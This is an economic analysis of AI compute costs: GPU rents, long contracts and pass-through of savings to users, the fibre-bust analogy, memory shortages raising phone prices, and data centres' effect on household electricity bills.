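Subscribers would also struggle to cover these commitments even if they had no other service to switch to. If subscriptions are about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, they bring in about $6.8 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. If Anthropic doubled every subscription price and nobody cancelled, it would gain another $6.8 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $70.7 billion it has to pay in the year to September 2027.

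Most of the money would have to come from businesses that pay for each request. They have staff to compare suppliers, and some could use an open-weight model for part of the work. Businesses that could not switch would either earn less or raise their own prices, so a household might pay slightly more for its accounting software. Subscriptions make up a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so OpenAI's subscribers are more exposed to a price rise, but they can move to Google for $4.99 a month.

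## Would cheaper computing reach users?

If AI companies have built too much, AI chips will become cheap to rent. Pass-through is the share of a change in a seller's cost that shows up in its price. If a lab's cost of answering a request falls by $1 and it cuts its price by 70 cents, the pass-through is 0.7 and the lab keeps the other 30 cents.

### How much of a saving reaches the price

When many sellers compete, pass-through depends on two elasticities:

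pass-through = 1 / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity)

The demand elasticity is the price elasticity from the last section. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the demand elasticity is 2 and the supply elasticity is 4, two thirds of a saving reaches customers. If anyone can rent more chips at the going rate, the supply elasticity is very large and pass-through is close to 1. If every chip is in use and new ones take a year to arrive, both are close to 0. Cheaper electricity would then not lower AI prices, because the same chips would still serve the same number of customers.

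A single seller with a constant cost per customer and straight-line demand passes on half of a change in cost, because its most profitable price is halfway between its cost and the most anyone would pay. If the most anyone would pay is $30 and the cost is $10, the price is $20. If the cost falls to $6, the price falls only to $18.

The shape of demand matters as much as the number of sellers. In the last section's example, a lab whose cost fell by $4 did best by cutting its price by $8, because its customers were equally sensitive to price at every level. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, give a general formula that covers such cases. When costs are constant and the strength of competition does not change, it reduces to

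pass-through = 1 / (1 + θ/m)

Here θ measures market power. It is 0 under perfect competition, 1 for a single seller, and 1/n for n equal sellers that each choose how much to sell. The curvature of demand, m, is 1 for a straight line and −2 in the example with the $8 cut. With straight-line demand, two sellers pass on two thirds of a saving and five pass on five sixths. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, corrected a different part of the original paper, on extra supply from outside the market. That part would matter if lenders repossessed many chips at once.

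Hardware is also only part of what a lab spends. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about 58 per cent of its revenue, so if that whole bill halved and Anthropic passed on all the savings, its prices would fall by about 29 per cent.

### What can hold the saving back

Long contracts slow the passing of lower computing costs to users mainly by keeping chips away from start-ups that could undercut existing companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that for most of 2026, nearly all new capacity went into contracts of up to five years, and the market for rentals under three years almost stopped, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

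The contract price matters less, because a fixed payment does not change the most profitable price for a lab to charge. If a lab must pay $4 an hour for a chip but could rent it out for $2, it gives up $2 an hour by using the chip itself. Some labs may already be thinking this way, since The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some AI developers seem to have rented too much.

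Debt has a similar effect. A company that owes more on its chips than they are worth can't repay the loan by selling them, and will struggle to borrow for better ones. Another company then has to bring in the cheaper machines, and it needs a lender too. SemiAnalysis writes that most banks still rely on a contract or guarantee from an investment-grade company when they lend against chips. A newcomer that plans to win customers with low prices usually has neither.

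### A lab that pays $4 and a newcomer that pays $2

Suppose one chip produces one batch of answers an hour, and staff and other expenses add $1 to the cost of each batch. The lab signed a five-year contract at $4 per chip-hour when everyone paid that much, so each batch costs it $5. Chip rents then fall to $2, and a newcomer can produce the same batch for $3.

If anyone can enter the market, newcomers keep arriving until the price falls from $5 to $3, and users get the whole saving. The lab now takes in $3 a batch and spends $1 on other costs, leaving $2 towards its $4 rent. If its contract covers a billion chip-hours a year, it is short by $2 billion a year. It keeps selling because it would still owe the full $4 if it stopped.

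Suppose the lender lent to the company that owns the chips, and that for each chip-hour the owner pays 60 cents in running costs and owes the lender $2.60. While the lab pays $4, the owner has $3.40 left after running costs, or $1.31 for every $1 due. If the lab goes bankrupt and the next tenant pays $2, the owner has $1.40 left, which covers 54 per cent of the loan payment. The lender can accept less or take the chips. Either way the chips keep running, because $2 is well above the 60-cent running cost, so users may not notice that a company has failed.

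Now suppose only two companies can make a good enough model, the lab and a rival whose own $4 contract has just ended. Demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and nobody would pay more than $14 a batch. Each company chooses how much to sell and can rent extra chips, or rent out spare ones, for $2.

| | Price before | Price after | Lab's profit on a batch from a $4 chip | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
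| Free entry | $5.00 | $3.00 | Falls from $0 to −$2.00 | Loses money if the lab fails |
| Two sellers | $8.00 | $6.67 | Falls from $3.00 to $1.67 | Still paid in full |

With two sellers, users get $1.33 of the $2 saving on each batch. The lab earns less than before but can still pay its rent, and the lender is safe. With free entry, users get the full $2 and the lab loses that amount. Cheaper computing is therefore most likely to bankrupt a company with an old contract when users get the most benefit from it.

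Most labs with long contracts were in the opposite position in late 2026, because rents had risen and a contract from 2025 usually cost less than a new one. The lab in the example is most like the buyers who signed during the shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April 2026 some companies were paying more than the going rate to secure chips for several years.

### What has happened to chip rents?

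Rents for AI chips fell through most of 2025. Amazon's cloud business cut its rental price for Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, by about 44 per cent that June, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents then rose 40 per cent by spring 2026, and attributes the rise to a rush of demand for Anthropic's models and open-weight ones. Rents for the newer B200 rose even faster, according to Tunguz, a venture investor, who used an index from the data company Ornn.

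| Period | Chip | Rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to spring 2026 | H100 | From $1.70 to $2.35 |
| Early March to late April 2026 | B200 | From $2.31 to $4.95 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 in actual deals, $3.53 advertised |

The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised and actual rents differed by 79 cents, so comparing rents from different sources can easily show a rise or fall that didn't happen. A company that signed for B200s at April's $4.95 would be in nearly the same position as the lab in the example if rents returned to their March level.

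Age still lowers the rent a chip can earn during a shortage. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the rent for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These changes are approximate because the listings changed over that time, but a lender with old chips as collateral saw its security weaken even in a boom.

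Chip rents first showed signs of falling in November 2026. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's top chips, the B300 and GB300, dropped 10 per cent that month, the first monthly fall it had recorded for most contracts. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its rate for small clusters of recent Nvidia chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX then offered them to other tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate.

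By contrast, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that smaller cloud companies' rents rose in November, by 6.7 per cent for the H100 and 10.9 per cent for the B200. Both reports could be right. According to Parekh, Ornn's B200 index peaked in early November and then fell by about 9 per cent, so the month's average could still have been higher than October's.

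More computing capacity is on the way. 凤凰网 lists 600 megawatts from cloud companies that work with Nvidia, 3 gigawatts that SpaceX is building, and about 300 megawatts that new American export rules have taken away from overseas customers. JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips with slower connections, and still rising steeply for large, fast ones. SpaceX rents out chips, which gives Musk an interest in saying this, but it was also trying to rent chips from others at the time. If Musk is right, start-ups will see lower rents before the largest labs do.

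### AI became cheaper while chips became dearer

The price of AI of a given quality has fallen every year since at least 2023, even in 2026, when chip rents were rising. Researchers disagree about how quickly it has fallen, mainly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research group, measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test and found that the cost of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used a similar method on more data. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracked the prices of the models people bought, adjusted for quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured how long prices took to halve in each class of model.

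| Study | What it measures | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price of a fixed test score, to March 2025 | 89% to 99.9% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed test score | 80% to 90% |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price adjusted for quality, February 2024 to October 2026 | About 70% |
| Du | Price of cheap and mid-range models | 47% and 36% |

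The 70 per cent figure is probably the best guide to what customers saved, because few of them simply buy the cheapest model that reaches a given score on one test. The same study found that the posted price of a model already on sale usually doesn't change, so customers generally had to switch models to save anything.

There were exceptions in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 per cent three weeks after launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists a series of cuts that the two labs seem to have made in response to each other. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million tokens sent, $30 per million received and 50 cents per million re-read from earlier in a conversation. By the end of September its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $2, $10 and 10 cents.

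The price for re-reading matters most for AI agents, which re-read the whole conversation at every step. Suppose an agent re-reads 9.7 million tokens during a job, takes in 200,000 new ones and writes 100,000. The job would have cost $8.85 at June prices and $2.37 at September prices.

The most capable models did not get cheaper in the same way. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost the same in September, though Anthropic cut the price of re-reading the same input by three quarters. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) found in May that the prices of OpenAI's flagship models had fallen and then risen again. So people who always use the newest model pay about as much per token as before, but get a better model.

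### How much came from hardware?

*The Price of Progress* tried to separate the causes of falling prices by looking at open-weight models, whose prices stay close to the cost of running them, and removing the fall in hardware prices. It attributed the remaining improvement, a factor of about three a year, to better algorithms. Prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year in total, so hardware and competition together account for a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3.

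In an interview covered by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel also attributes most of the improvement to the models. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 30 times better than the previous generation when engineers set them up as well as possible, and that the models improved by more than that over three years. The chips alone would not make prices 30 times lower for users, because newer chips rent for more, so the chipmaker and the chip's owner keep part of the gain.

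OpenAI's price cut for Luna can be roughly split up too. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says the company used its own model to rewrite the software that runs on its chips, which lowered the cost of serving by 20 per cent. Other experiments raised the efficiency of producing tokens by more than 15 per cent. If both gains applied fully to Luna, they would cut a $1 price to about 70 cents, but OpenAI charged 20 cents. Some of the remaining 50-cent reduction may come from savings that OpenAI did not quantify, such as spreading requests more evenly across its machines.

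Competition probably explains much of the rest. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Woolf notes that on OpenAI's chart, Luna at its old price would have lost to a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. A seller that cuts its price by far more than its costs fell is giving up profit to keep customers.

Falling token prices worry investors. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that providing AI costs more than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing. By Parekh's figures, rents for B200 chips rose 48 per cent from late August to late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent. A lab that paid those rents and charged those prices would need to get about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. Few labs are in exactly that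 position, because most rent under older contracts, and Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model needs less computing than the one before it. Comparing rents with token prices therefore exaggerates the squeeze on margins, although the squeeze is real.

### Why bills rise when prices fall

A customer's bill is the price multiplied by the amount used. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes, the average price that customers paid for AI models fell 39 per cent from the month before. A 64 per cent rise in usage would have kept spending level, but usage rose 79 per cent, so spending rose 8 per cent.

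Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. AI agents strengthen the effect, because a person who used to ask a chatbot ten questions can now leave an agent to work for hours. People also give better models harder and longer jobs. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, showing that the cost per token fell to 43 per cent of its April level by October while total spending rose.

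A higher bill of this sort isn't a loss to customers, since they chose to buy more, but it can still exceed their budget, as Uber found. The effect also seems to be weakening. Spending grew by 40 per cent in October and a fifth as fast in November. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending the most because cheap models now do much of the work. That helps those companies but hurts a lab that needs its revenue to grow several times over to pay for its computing.

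OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) explains that when the company cut Luna's price, it kept subscription prices the same, but each use of Luna now counts less against a subscriber's allowance. If that deduction fell in proportion to the price, a subscriber gets five times as much use of Luna for the same $20. Subscribers who never reached the limit gain nothing from this.

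### What happened to the fibre

The telecoms bust shows how a glut can develop. American companies laid about 80 million miles of optical fibre between 1996 and 2001, counting each strand in a cable separately. They expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did, and extra strands cost little once a crew had dug the trench. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many signals down one strand. The research firm TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that under 3 per cent of fibre was in use, and by a widely repeated estimate about 85 per cent was still unused in 2005.

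Wholesale prices collapsed. William Norton, who collected network operators' prices for years, recorded what they paid to send traffic across the internet:

| Year | Price per megabit per second, per month |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $1,200 |
| 2000 | $675 |
| 2003 | $120 |
| 2005 | $75 |

Prices were falling by 25 per cent a year before the crash, and then fell by 44 per cent a year until 2003. The investors who had paid for the networks lost heavily. WorldCom's bondholders got back about 36 cents on the dollar. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002 owing $12.4 billion, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million.

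Households saw much less of the saving. Greenstein and McDevitt, two economists who studied more than 1,500 American broadband contracts, found that prices fell by only 3 to 10 per cent between 2004 and 2009, after adjusting for quality. The cheap fibre ran between cities. For the connection into the home, most households could choose only between one cable company and one telephone company, and neither had much reason to pass the saving on. Most people waited about five years to benefit, and then gained mainly from better services, not smaller bills. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, by which time nearly half of American adults had broadband at home, up from 3 per cent in 2000.

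### Why chips are a poor substitute for fibre

Optical fibre left unused for five years still works as well as new fibre, and better equipment at each end can make it carry more data than its builders planned. An AI chip's working life is about five years. If users had to wait as long for the benefits of an AI bust as they did for cheap fibre, most of the chips would be obsolete by then.

Cheap chips would still help for a while. Suppose a new chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and costs 60 cents an hour to run. Its owner needs about $1.28 an hour to break even, before interest. A buyer who picks up a two-year-old chip at a bankruptcy sale for $10,000 needs only 98 cents an hour over the remaining three years, so rents could stay about a quarter lower for that time. After that, someone has to buy new chips at full price, or computing becomes scarce again. Only the buildings and power connections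 would last much longer.

Other differences favour AI users. Customers can reach any lab over an existing connection, so AI has no equivalent of the last stretch of cable. Open-weight models let a newcomer with cheap chips start selling within days. A fall in rents should therefore reach users much faster than cheap fibre did, as long as some sellers have spare chips.

The chips were also busy in 2026, whereas most of the fibre had never carried any traffic. That could change quickly, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks. But AI prices fell by about 70 per cent a year while computing was scarce, mostly because of better software and competition, so a bust would add to savings users already get. It could also slow the fall in prices, because the labs that would run short of money pay for much of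 the research that makes AI cheaper.

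## Who pays when chips and memory get dearer?

AI became cheaper in 2026, but phones and laptops became more expensive, largely because they need the same memory chips as AI data centres. People who never use AI therefore pay more too. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports a December forecast by the research firm IDC that the average smartphone will sell for $682 in 2027, up from about $455 in 2025.

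### From an AI server to a cheap phone

Phones and computers need two kinds of memory chip: DRAM, which holds whatever the device is working on, and NAND flash, which stores files. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the world's advanced memory. Rojas (2026) writes in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that ordinary computers are no longer these companies' top priority. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Factories make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same silicon wafers.

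Micron said in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio rises with each generation. If a factory making 100 units of ordinary DRAM moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM, it then makes 80 units of ordinary DRAM and about 7 of HBM, so phone makers have a fifth less to buy.

AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM, and by 2026 this demand may have mattered more than demand for HBM. HBM used to sell for four to five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary server memory. Since a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area, a wafer of HBM earned roughly 50% more. The research firm TrendForce expected the price multiple to shrink to between one and two by the end of 2026 (I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*). At a multiple of two,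 a wafer of HBM earns a third less than a wafer of ordinary server memory. TrendForce says that extra orders for server modules from North American cloud companies were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026 (第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026)).

A small shortage of memory can raise its price a lot, because phones do not work without it. In *Forecast*, a Gartner note from March, Pant (2026) put the 2026 shortfall at 6.3 per cent and the resulting price rise at 125 per cent. On those figures, each 1 per cent increase in price reduces demand by only about 0.05 per cent.

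Dearer memory raises the cost of cheap phones most relative to their price. If a $150 phone contains $20 of memory and memory becomes 4.5 times as expensive, the phone costs another $70 to make, which is 47 per cent of its old price. A $1,000 phone with $60 of memory costs another $210 to make, or 21 per cent of its old price.

### Why new factories take years

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors in June 2026 that the company could not yet see when memory supply would catch up with demand. According to the transcript, *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, increasing supply now depends mainly on building new factories, which need scarce permits, power and skilled builders. Makers used to get much of their output growth by fitting more memory on each wafer, but each new generation of the technology adds less than the one before.

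Micron's first new factory in Idaho should start producing wafers in mid-2027 and its second in late 2028. Micron broke ground in New York only in January 2026. Buying an existing building is faster, and Micron expects to be shipping by mid-2027 from one it acquired in Taiwan. Memory makers have also converted space from NAND to DRAM, which makes storage scarcer.

### What happened to prices

The table shows how much contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose each quarter. The first row is from Evertiq (2026), and the forecasts are from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The figure for early 2026 is rougher and covers phone makers' memory costs. It is from IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

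| Quarter | Rise from the quarter before |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% |
| First half of 2026 | Roughly 50–100% a quarter |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) |
| January–March 2027 | 5–10% (forecast) |
| April–June 2027 | 3–8% (forecast) |
| Second half of 2027 | 0–5% a quarter (forecast) |

Prices are still rising, but more slowly. If TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is right, ordinary DRAM will cost 8 to 31 per cent more at the end of that year than at the start.

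IDC says phone makers' memory costs rose by about 350 per cent in a year. The research firm Counterpoint found that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*). The average price was therefore 4.5 times as high, a similar increase to IDC's figure.

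### What happened to phones and computers

PC makers raised prices first. Phone makers mostly waited until their summer 2026 launches, according to *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (Gibson, 2026). IDC's forecasts are below. Where IDC did not give a 2025 figure, it is calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
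| Average price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Total value | $577 billion | $638 billion | $650 billion |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

On IDC's figures, buyers would pay $73 billion more in 2027 than in 2025 and get 314 million fewer phones. For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, there would be 75 in 2027 and 78 in 2028. Counterpoint expects a smaller drop, to about 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028 (GeekRadar, *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025*, 2026).

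The average phone price is rising faster than the prices of comparable phones because cheap phones are disappearing. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones costing under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. If those phones cost $130 on average and no prices changed, that drop alone would lift the average from $455 to about $585. By this estimate, higher prices for comparable phones account for less than half of the increase. The true share is probably larger, since some phones left the under-$200 group only because their prices rose.

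Someone who can no longer find a $130 phone is worse off even if the phones still on sale cost the same as before. In February, IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall most in the Middle East and Africa, by 20.6 per cent (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026). It expects Android shipments to fall 15.8 per cent in 2027 and Apple's to fall 2.8 per cent.

China Daily (2026) reports that makers have also cut specifications and dropped unprofitable entry-level models. In December 2025, Micron said it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

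### Who receives the extra money

In the quarter to May 2026, Micron's phone and PC division had revenue of $11.5 billion, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin rose from 24 to 87 per cent (Micron (2026)), which means that for every $100 of memory it sold to phone and PC makers, Micron spent $76 on production in 2025 and $13 in 2026. Across the whole company, revenue was 4.5 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of goods sold rose by about 10 per cent.

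The extra money that device buyers pay is mostly profit for memory makers and their shareholders. None of it helps an AI company repay its lenders. But AI debt contributes to higher device prices, because borrowed money lets AI companies outbid phone makers for memory.

### Tariffs, war and the memory cycle

American tariffs made some devices more expensive in 2025, before the shortage began. Sony raised the US price of its PlayStation 5 by $50 in August. A month later, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) still forecast falling memory prices for the first half of 2026. But American tariffs don't easily explain why phone sales are expected to fall fastest in the Middle East and Africa. Nabila Popal of IDC said of the shortage in February that tariffs and the pandemic "seem a joke compared to this".

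Raspberry Pi's prices allow a cleaner comparison because the British company sells the same small, cheap computer with different amounts of memory. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the version with 2 gigabytes rose from $50 to $65 and the one with 16 gigabytes rose from $120 to $205. The price of each extra gigabyte went from $5 to $10. Tariffs or shipping costs would have raised both prices by more similar amounts.

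The effect of AI is harder to separate from the usual memory cycle. Makers build too much when prices are high, then prices collapse, makers stop building, and a shortage follows. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, so some recovery was due. On its June call, an analyst said its gross margin was about 62 per cent at the last peak. At that margin, memory that cost $76 to make would sell for $200. An ordinary boom might therefore have doubled the 2025 price of $100, but phone makers were paying about $450.

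By that rough estimate, about 70 per cent of the increase is due to AI and anything else unusual about 2026. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) lists the war between the United States and Iran as a further constraint on the market, after the memory shortage.

### Do long contracts make the shortage worse?

IDC estimates that buyers have already locked in about half of the world's DRAM and NAND capacity through supply agreements and AI orders. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent, not purchase contracts, with Samsung and SK Hynix. The letters set a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which press reports put at about 40 per cent of world output.

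Micron says it had signed 16 contracts by June, covering about a fifth of its DRAM and a third of its NAND. All are take-or-pay. They typically run for five years, to the end of 2030, though automotive customers generally sign for three. The largest contracts set a minimum price and a maximum equal to the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Customers have pledged $22 billion, including $18 billion in cash deposits that Micron returns mostly in the second half of the term. Customers who abandon a contract do not get their money back, according to Fortune (2026).

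In the short run, such contracts push the shortage onto buyers without them. If factories make 100 units and buyers want 110, sharing the shortfall equally leaves each buyer with about 9 per cent less than it wants. If half of the buyers have contracts for everything they need, they take 55 units and the others get 45, about 18 per cent less than they want. Price caps have a similar effect. TrendForce says that nearly half of purchases are now under agreements that limit how much the price can rise, so the remaining buyers face any increase beyond the cap.

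*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent over two to three quarters, but TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing. Both forecasts could be right if the sources mean supply to buyers without contracts.

Over a longer period, contracts could lead to more factories by reducing what a maker could lose if it builds before the next collapse. Micron says they give it more confidence to invest, but it probably does not need the customers' money. It took in $25.4 billion from its business in that quarter, spent $7.1 billion on factories and equipment, and plans eventually to give all its spare cash to shareholders. IDC expects AI and servers to get most of the new capacity first. Phone buyers might benefit from these contracts around 2028 or later, after paying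 for them in 2026 and 2027.

Some companies outside AI also have supply contracts. Nine of Micron's 16 contract customers are smaller automotive companies, which now have a reserved supply.

### What dearer hardware does to AI users

Cloud companies are paying more as well. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that their capital spending will rise 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027, while memory's share of it rises from 47 to 68 per cent. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would account for $93 of that in 2026 and $202 in 2027, so spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. Much of the growth in AI spending in 2027 would come from higher memory prices rather than more data centres.

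How much of the price rise a lab pays depends on when it signed its contracts. Suppose a server cost $100 in 2025, including $20 of memory. At 4.5 times the price, the memory costs $90 and the server $170. A lab that fixed its rent in 2025 keeps paying rent based on the $100 price, and if its cloud company has not yet bought the server, the cloud company bears the extra $70. A lab that rents a new server in late 2026 could pay up to 70 per cent more. If computing is half of its costs, its total costs could rise by up to 35 per cent, but it sells to the same customers at the same prices as the first lab.

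Anthropic has both kinds of contract, and its expensive short-term computing contributed to its third-quarter loss. If hardware prices rose 20 per cent, it would owe another $30 to $35 billion under its $150 to $175 billion of agreements without a fixed price.

So far, the extra cost has mostly led to losses and tighter usage limits, not higher subscription prices. Google's planned price increases for developers may be an exception. The memory shortage is one reason labs were short of machines and tightened their limits. Micron says server buyers have been accepting slightly less memory per machine than planned so they can build more machines, much as phone makers do.

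### What if AI orders were cancelled?

Device buyers would probably gain from an AI bust. The low elasticity that made prices jump would also make them fall quickly. In March, Gartner forecast that servers would use 38 per cent of all DRAM in 2026. If server buyers cut their orders by a quarter, they would free 9.5 per cent of supply, more than the 6.3 per cent shortfall Gartner estimated. The shortage has probably grown since March, so closing it might now take a larger cut.

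Stockpiles would speed up the fall. Some phone makers raised their production plans in the autumn because they expected components to become scarcer, according to IDC. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that PC makers were still buying eagerly for the same reason. If these companies stopped expecting a shortage, they would use up their stock before ordering more.

Contracts would slow it down. Micron's agreements guarantee it at least $100 billion by the end of 2030, or about $22 billion a year. They cover about a quarter of its sales, and at June's pace that quarter would be worth about $41 billion a year. The minimum price therefore seems to be about half of the mid-2026 price. An analyst on the call estimated a similar ratio for one server module, with a minimum of $700 against a price of $1,500 at the time, though Micron would not confirm it. A phone maker with such a contract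 would be protected in a shortage but could pay more than its rivals in a glut.

Memory makers would also cut production. They did so after the last boom, and prices began to recover in late 2023. Mehrotra said in June that Micron would adjust its supply plans to the market. So buyers might have only a year or two of cheap memory, and a recession could leave many of them unable to afford a new phone anyway.

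Shop prices would follow some months later, once makers had sold the devices they built with expensive memory. In the earlier example, if memory fell to half its peak price, the $150 phone that had risen to $220 could sell for $175. Its maker may have stopped producing it by then, and would bring it back only if it decided a phone at that price was worth selling. Without a bust, IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

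## Do household electricity bills carry the risk?

AI data centres compete with households for electricity as well as memory chips. People can delay buying a new phone when prices rise, but they have to pay an electricity bill every month, which includes a share of the cost of power plants and lines their utility built long ago. Data centres can raise that bill in three ways.

| What raises the bill | When households pay | Effect of an AI bust |
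|---|---|---|
| More demand for a limited supply of power | Now | Prices would ease |
| New power lines and substations | Over decades, once the utility has built them | Utilities would build fewer, but customers would keep paying for finished ones |
| Power plants built for a data centre that leaves | Later | More data centres would leave |

Only the cost of abandoned plants depends on the AI companies' finances. The other two come from the building boom itself.

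### How a utility recovers the cost of a plant

In Louisiana, Virginia and many other states, one company has a monopoly on supplying electricity to homes in its area, and a state commission decides what it can charge. When the company builds a power plant, the commission lets it charge customers each year for part of the cost, plus a return on the cost it has not yet recovered. Regulated utilities therefore earn more when they build more. Energy Connects' *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* calls data centres a significant opportunity for them.

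Suppose a utility builds a $3 billion plant for one data centre, which has signed a 15-year contract. The utility recovers the cost in equal parts over 30 years and earns 8 per cent a year on the balance it has not yet recovered.

| Year | Cost not yet recovered | Charge for the year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 billion | $340 million | The data centre |
| 15 | $1.6 billion | $228 million | The data centre |
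| 16 | $1.5 billion | $220 million | Other customers, if the data centre has left |
| 30 | $0.1 billion | $108 million | Other customers, if the data centre has left |

By the end of its contract the data centre has paid about $4.3 billion, but half the construction cost is still outstanding. If it leaves, the other customers pay about $2.5 billion over the next 15 years, which regulators call a stranded cost. A million customers sharing this equally would each pay $220 in the first year, or $18 a month.

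The loss is smaller if someone else can use the plant. If demand has grown, the other customers get a plant with 15 years of life left for $1.5 billion, which may be much less than a new one would cost. If it hasn't, the utility can sell the power on the wholesale market. Sales that earned $80 million a year above running costs would cut the first year's charge from $220 million to $140 million.

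A commission can refuse costs that a utility incurred imprudently, and the utility's shareholders then pay. But it judges a decision by what the utility knew at the time, so customers can still have to pay for a plant that turns out to be useless. Customers in South Carolina are still paying for two nuclear reactors that their utilities abandoned half-built in 2017.

In Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, most power plants belong to competing companies, whose owners take the loss if nobody needs the power. Households there are less likely to pay for unneeded plants, but they pay market prices, which have risen quickly.

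### What households already pay

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions, normally three years ahead, that set what power plant owners are paid to be available when demand is highest. This capacity payment is separate from the price of electricity. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the price in each auction. The last column below shows the yearly cost for a household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak demand, if its supplier passes on the whole price.

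| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Cost to the household |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $356 |

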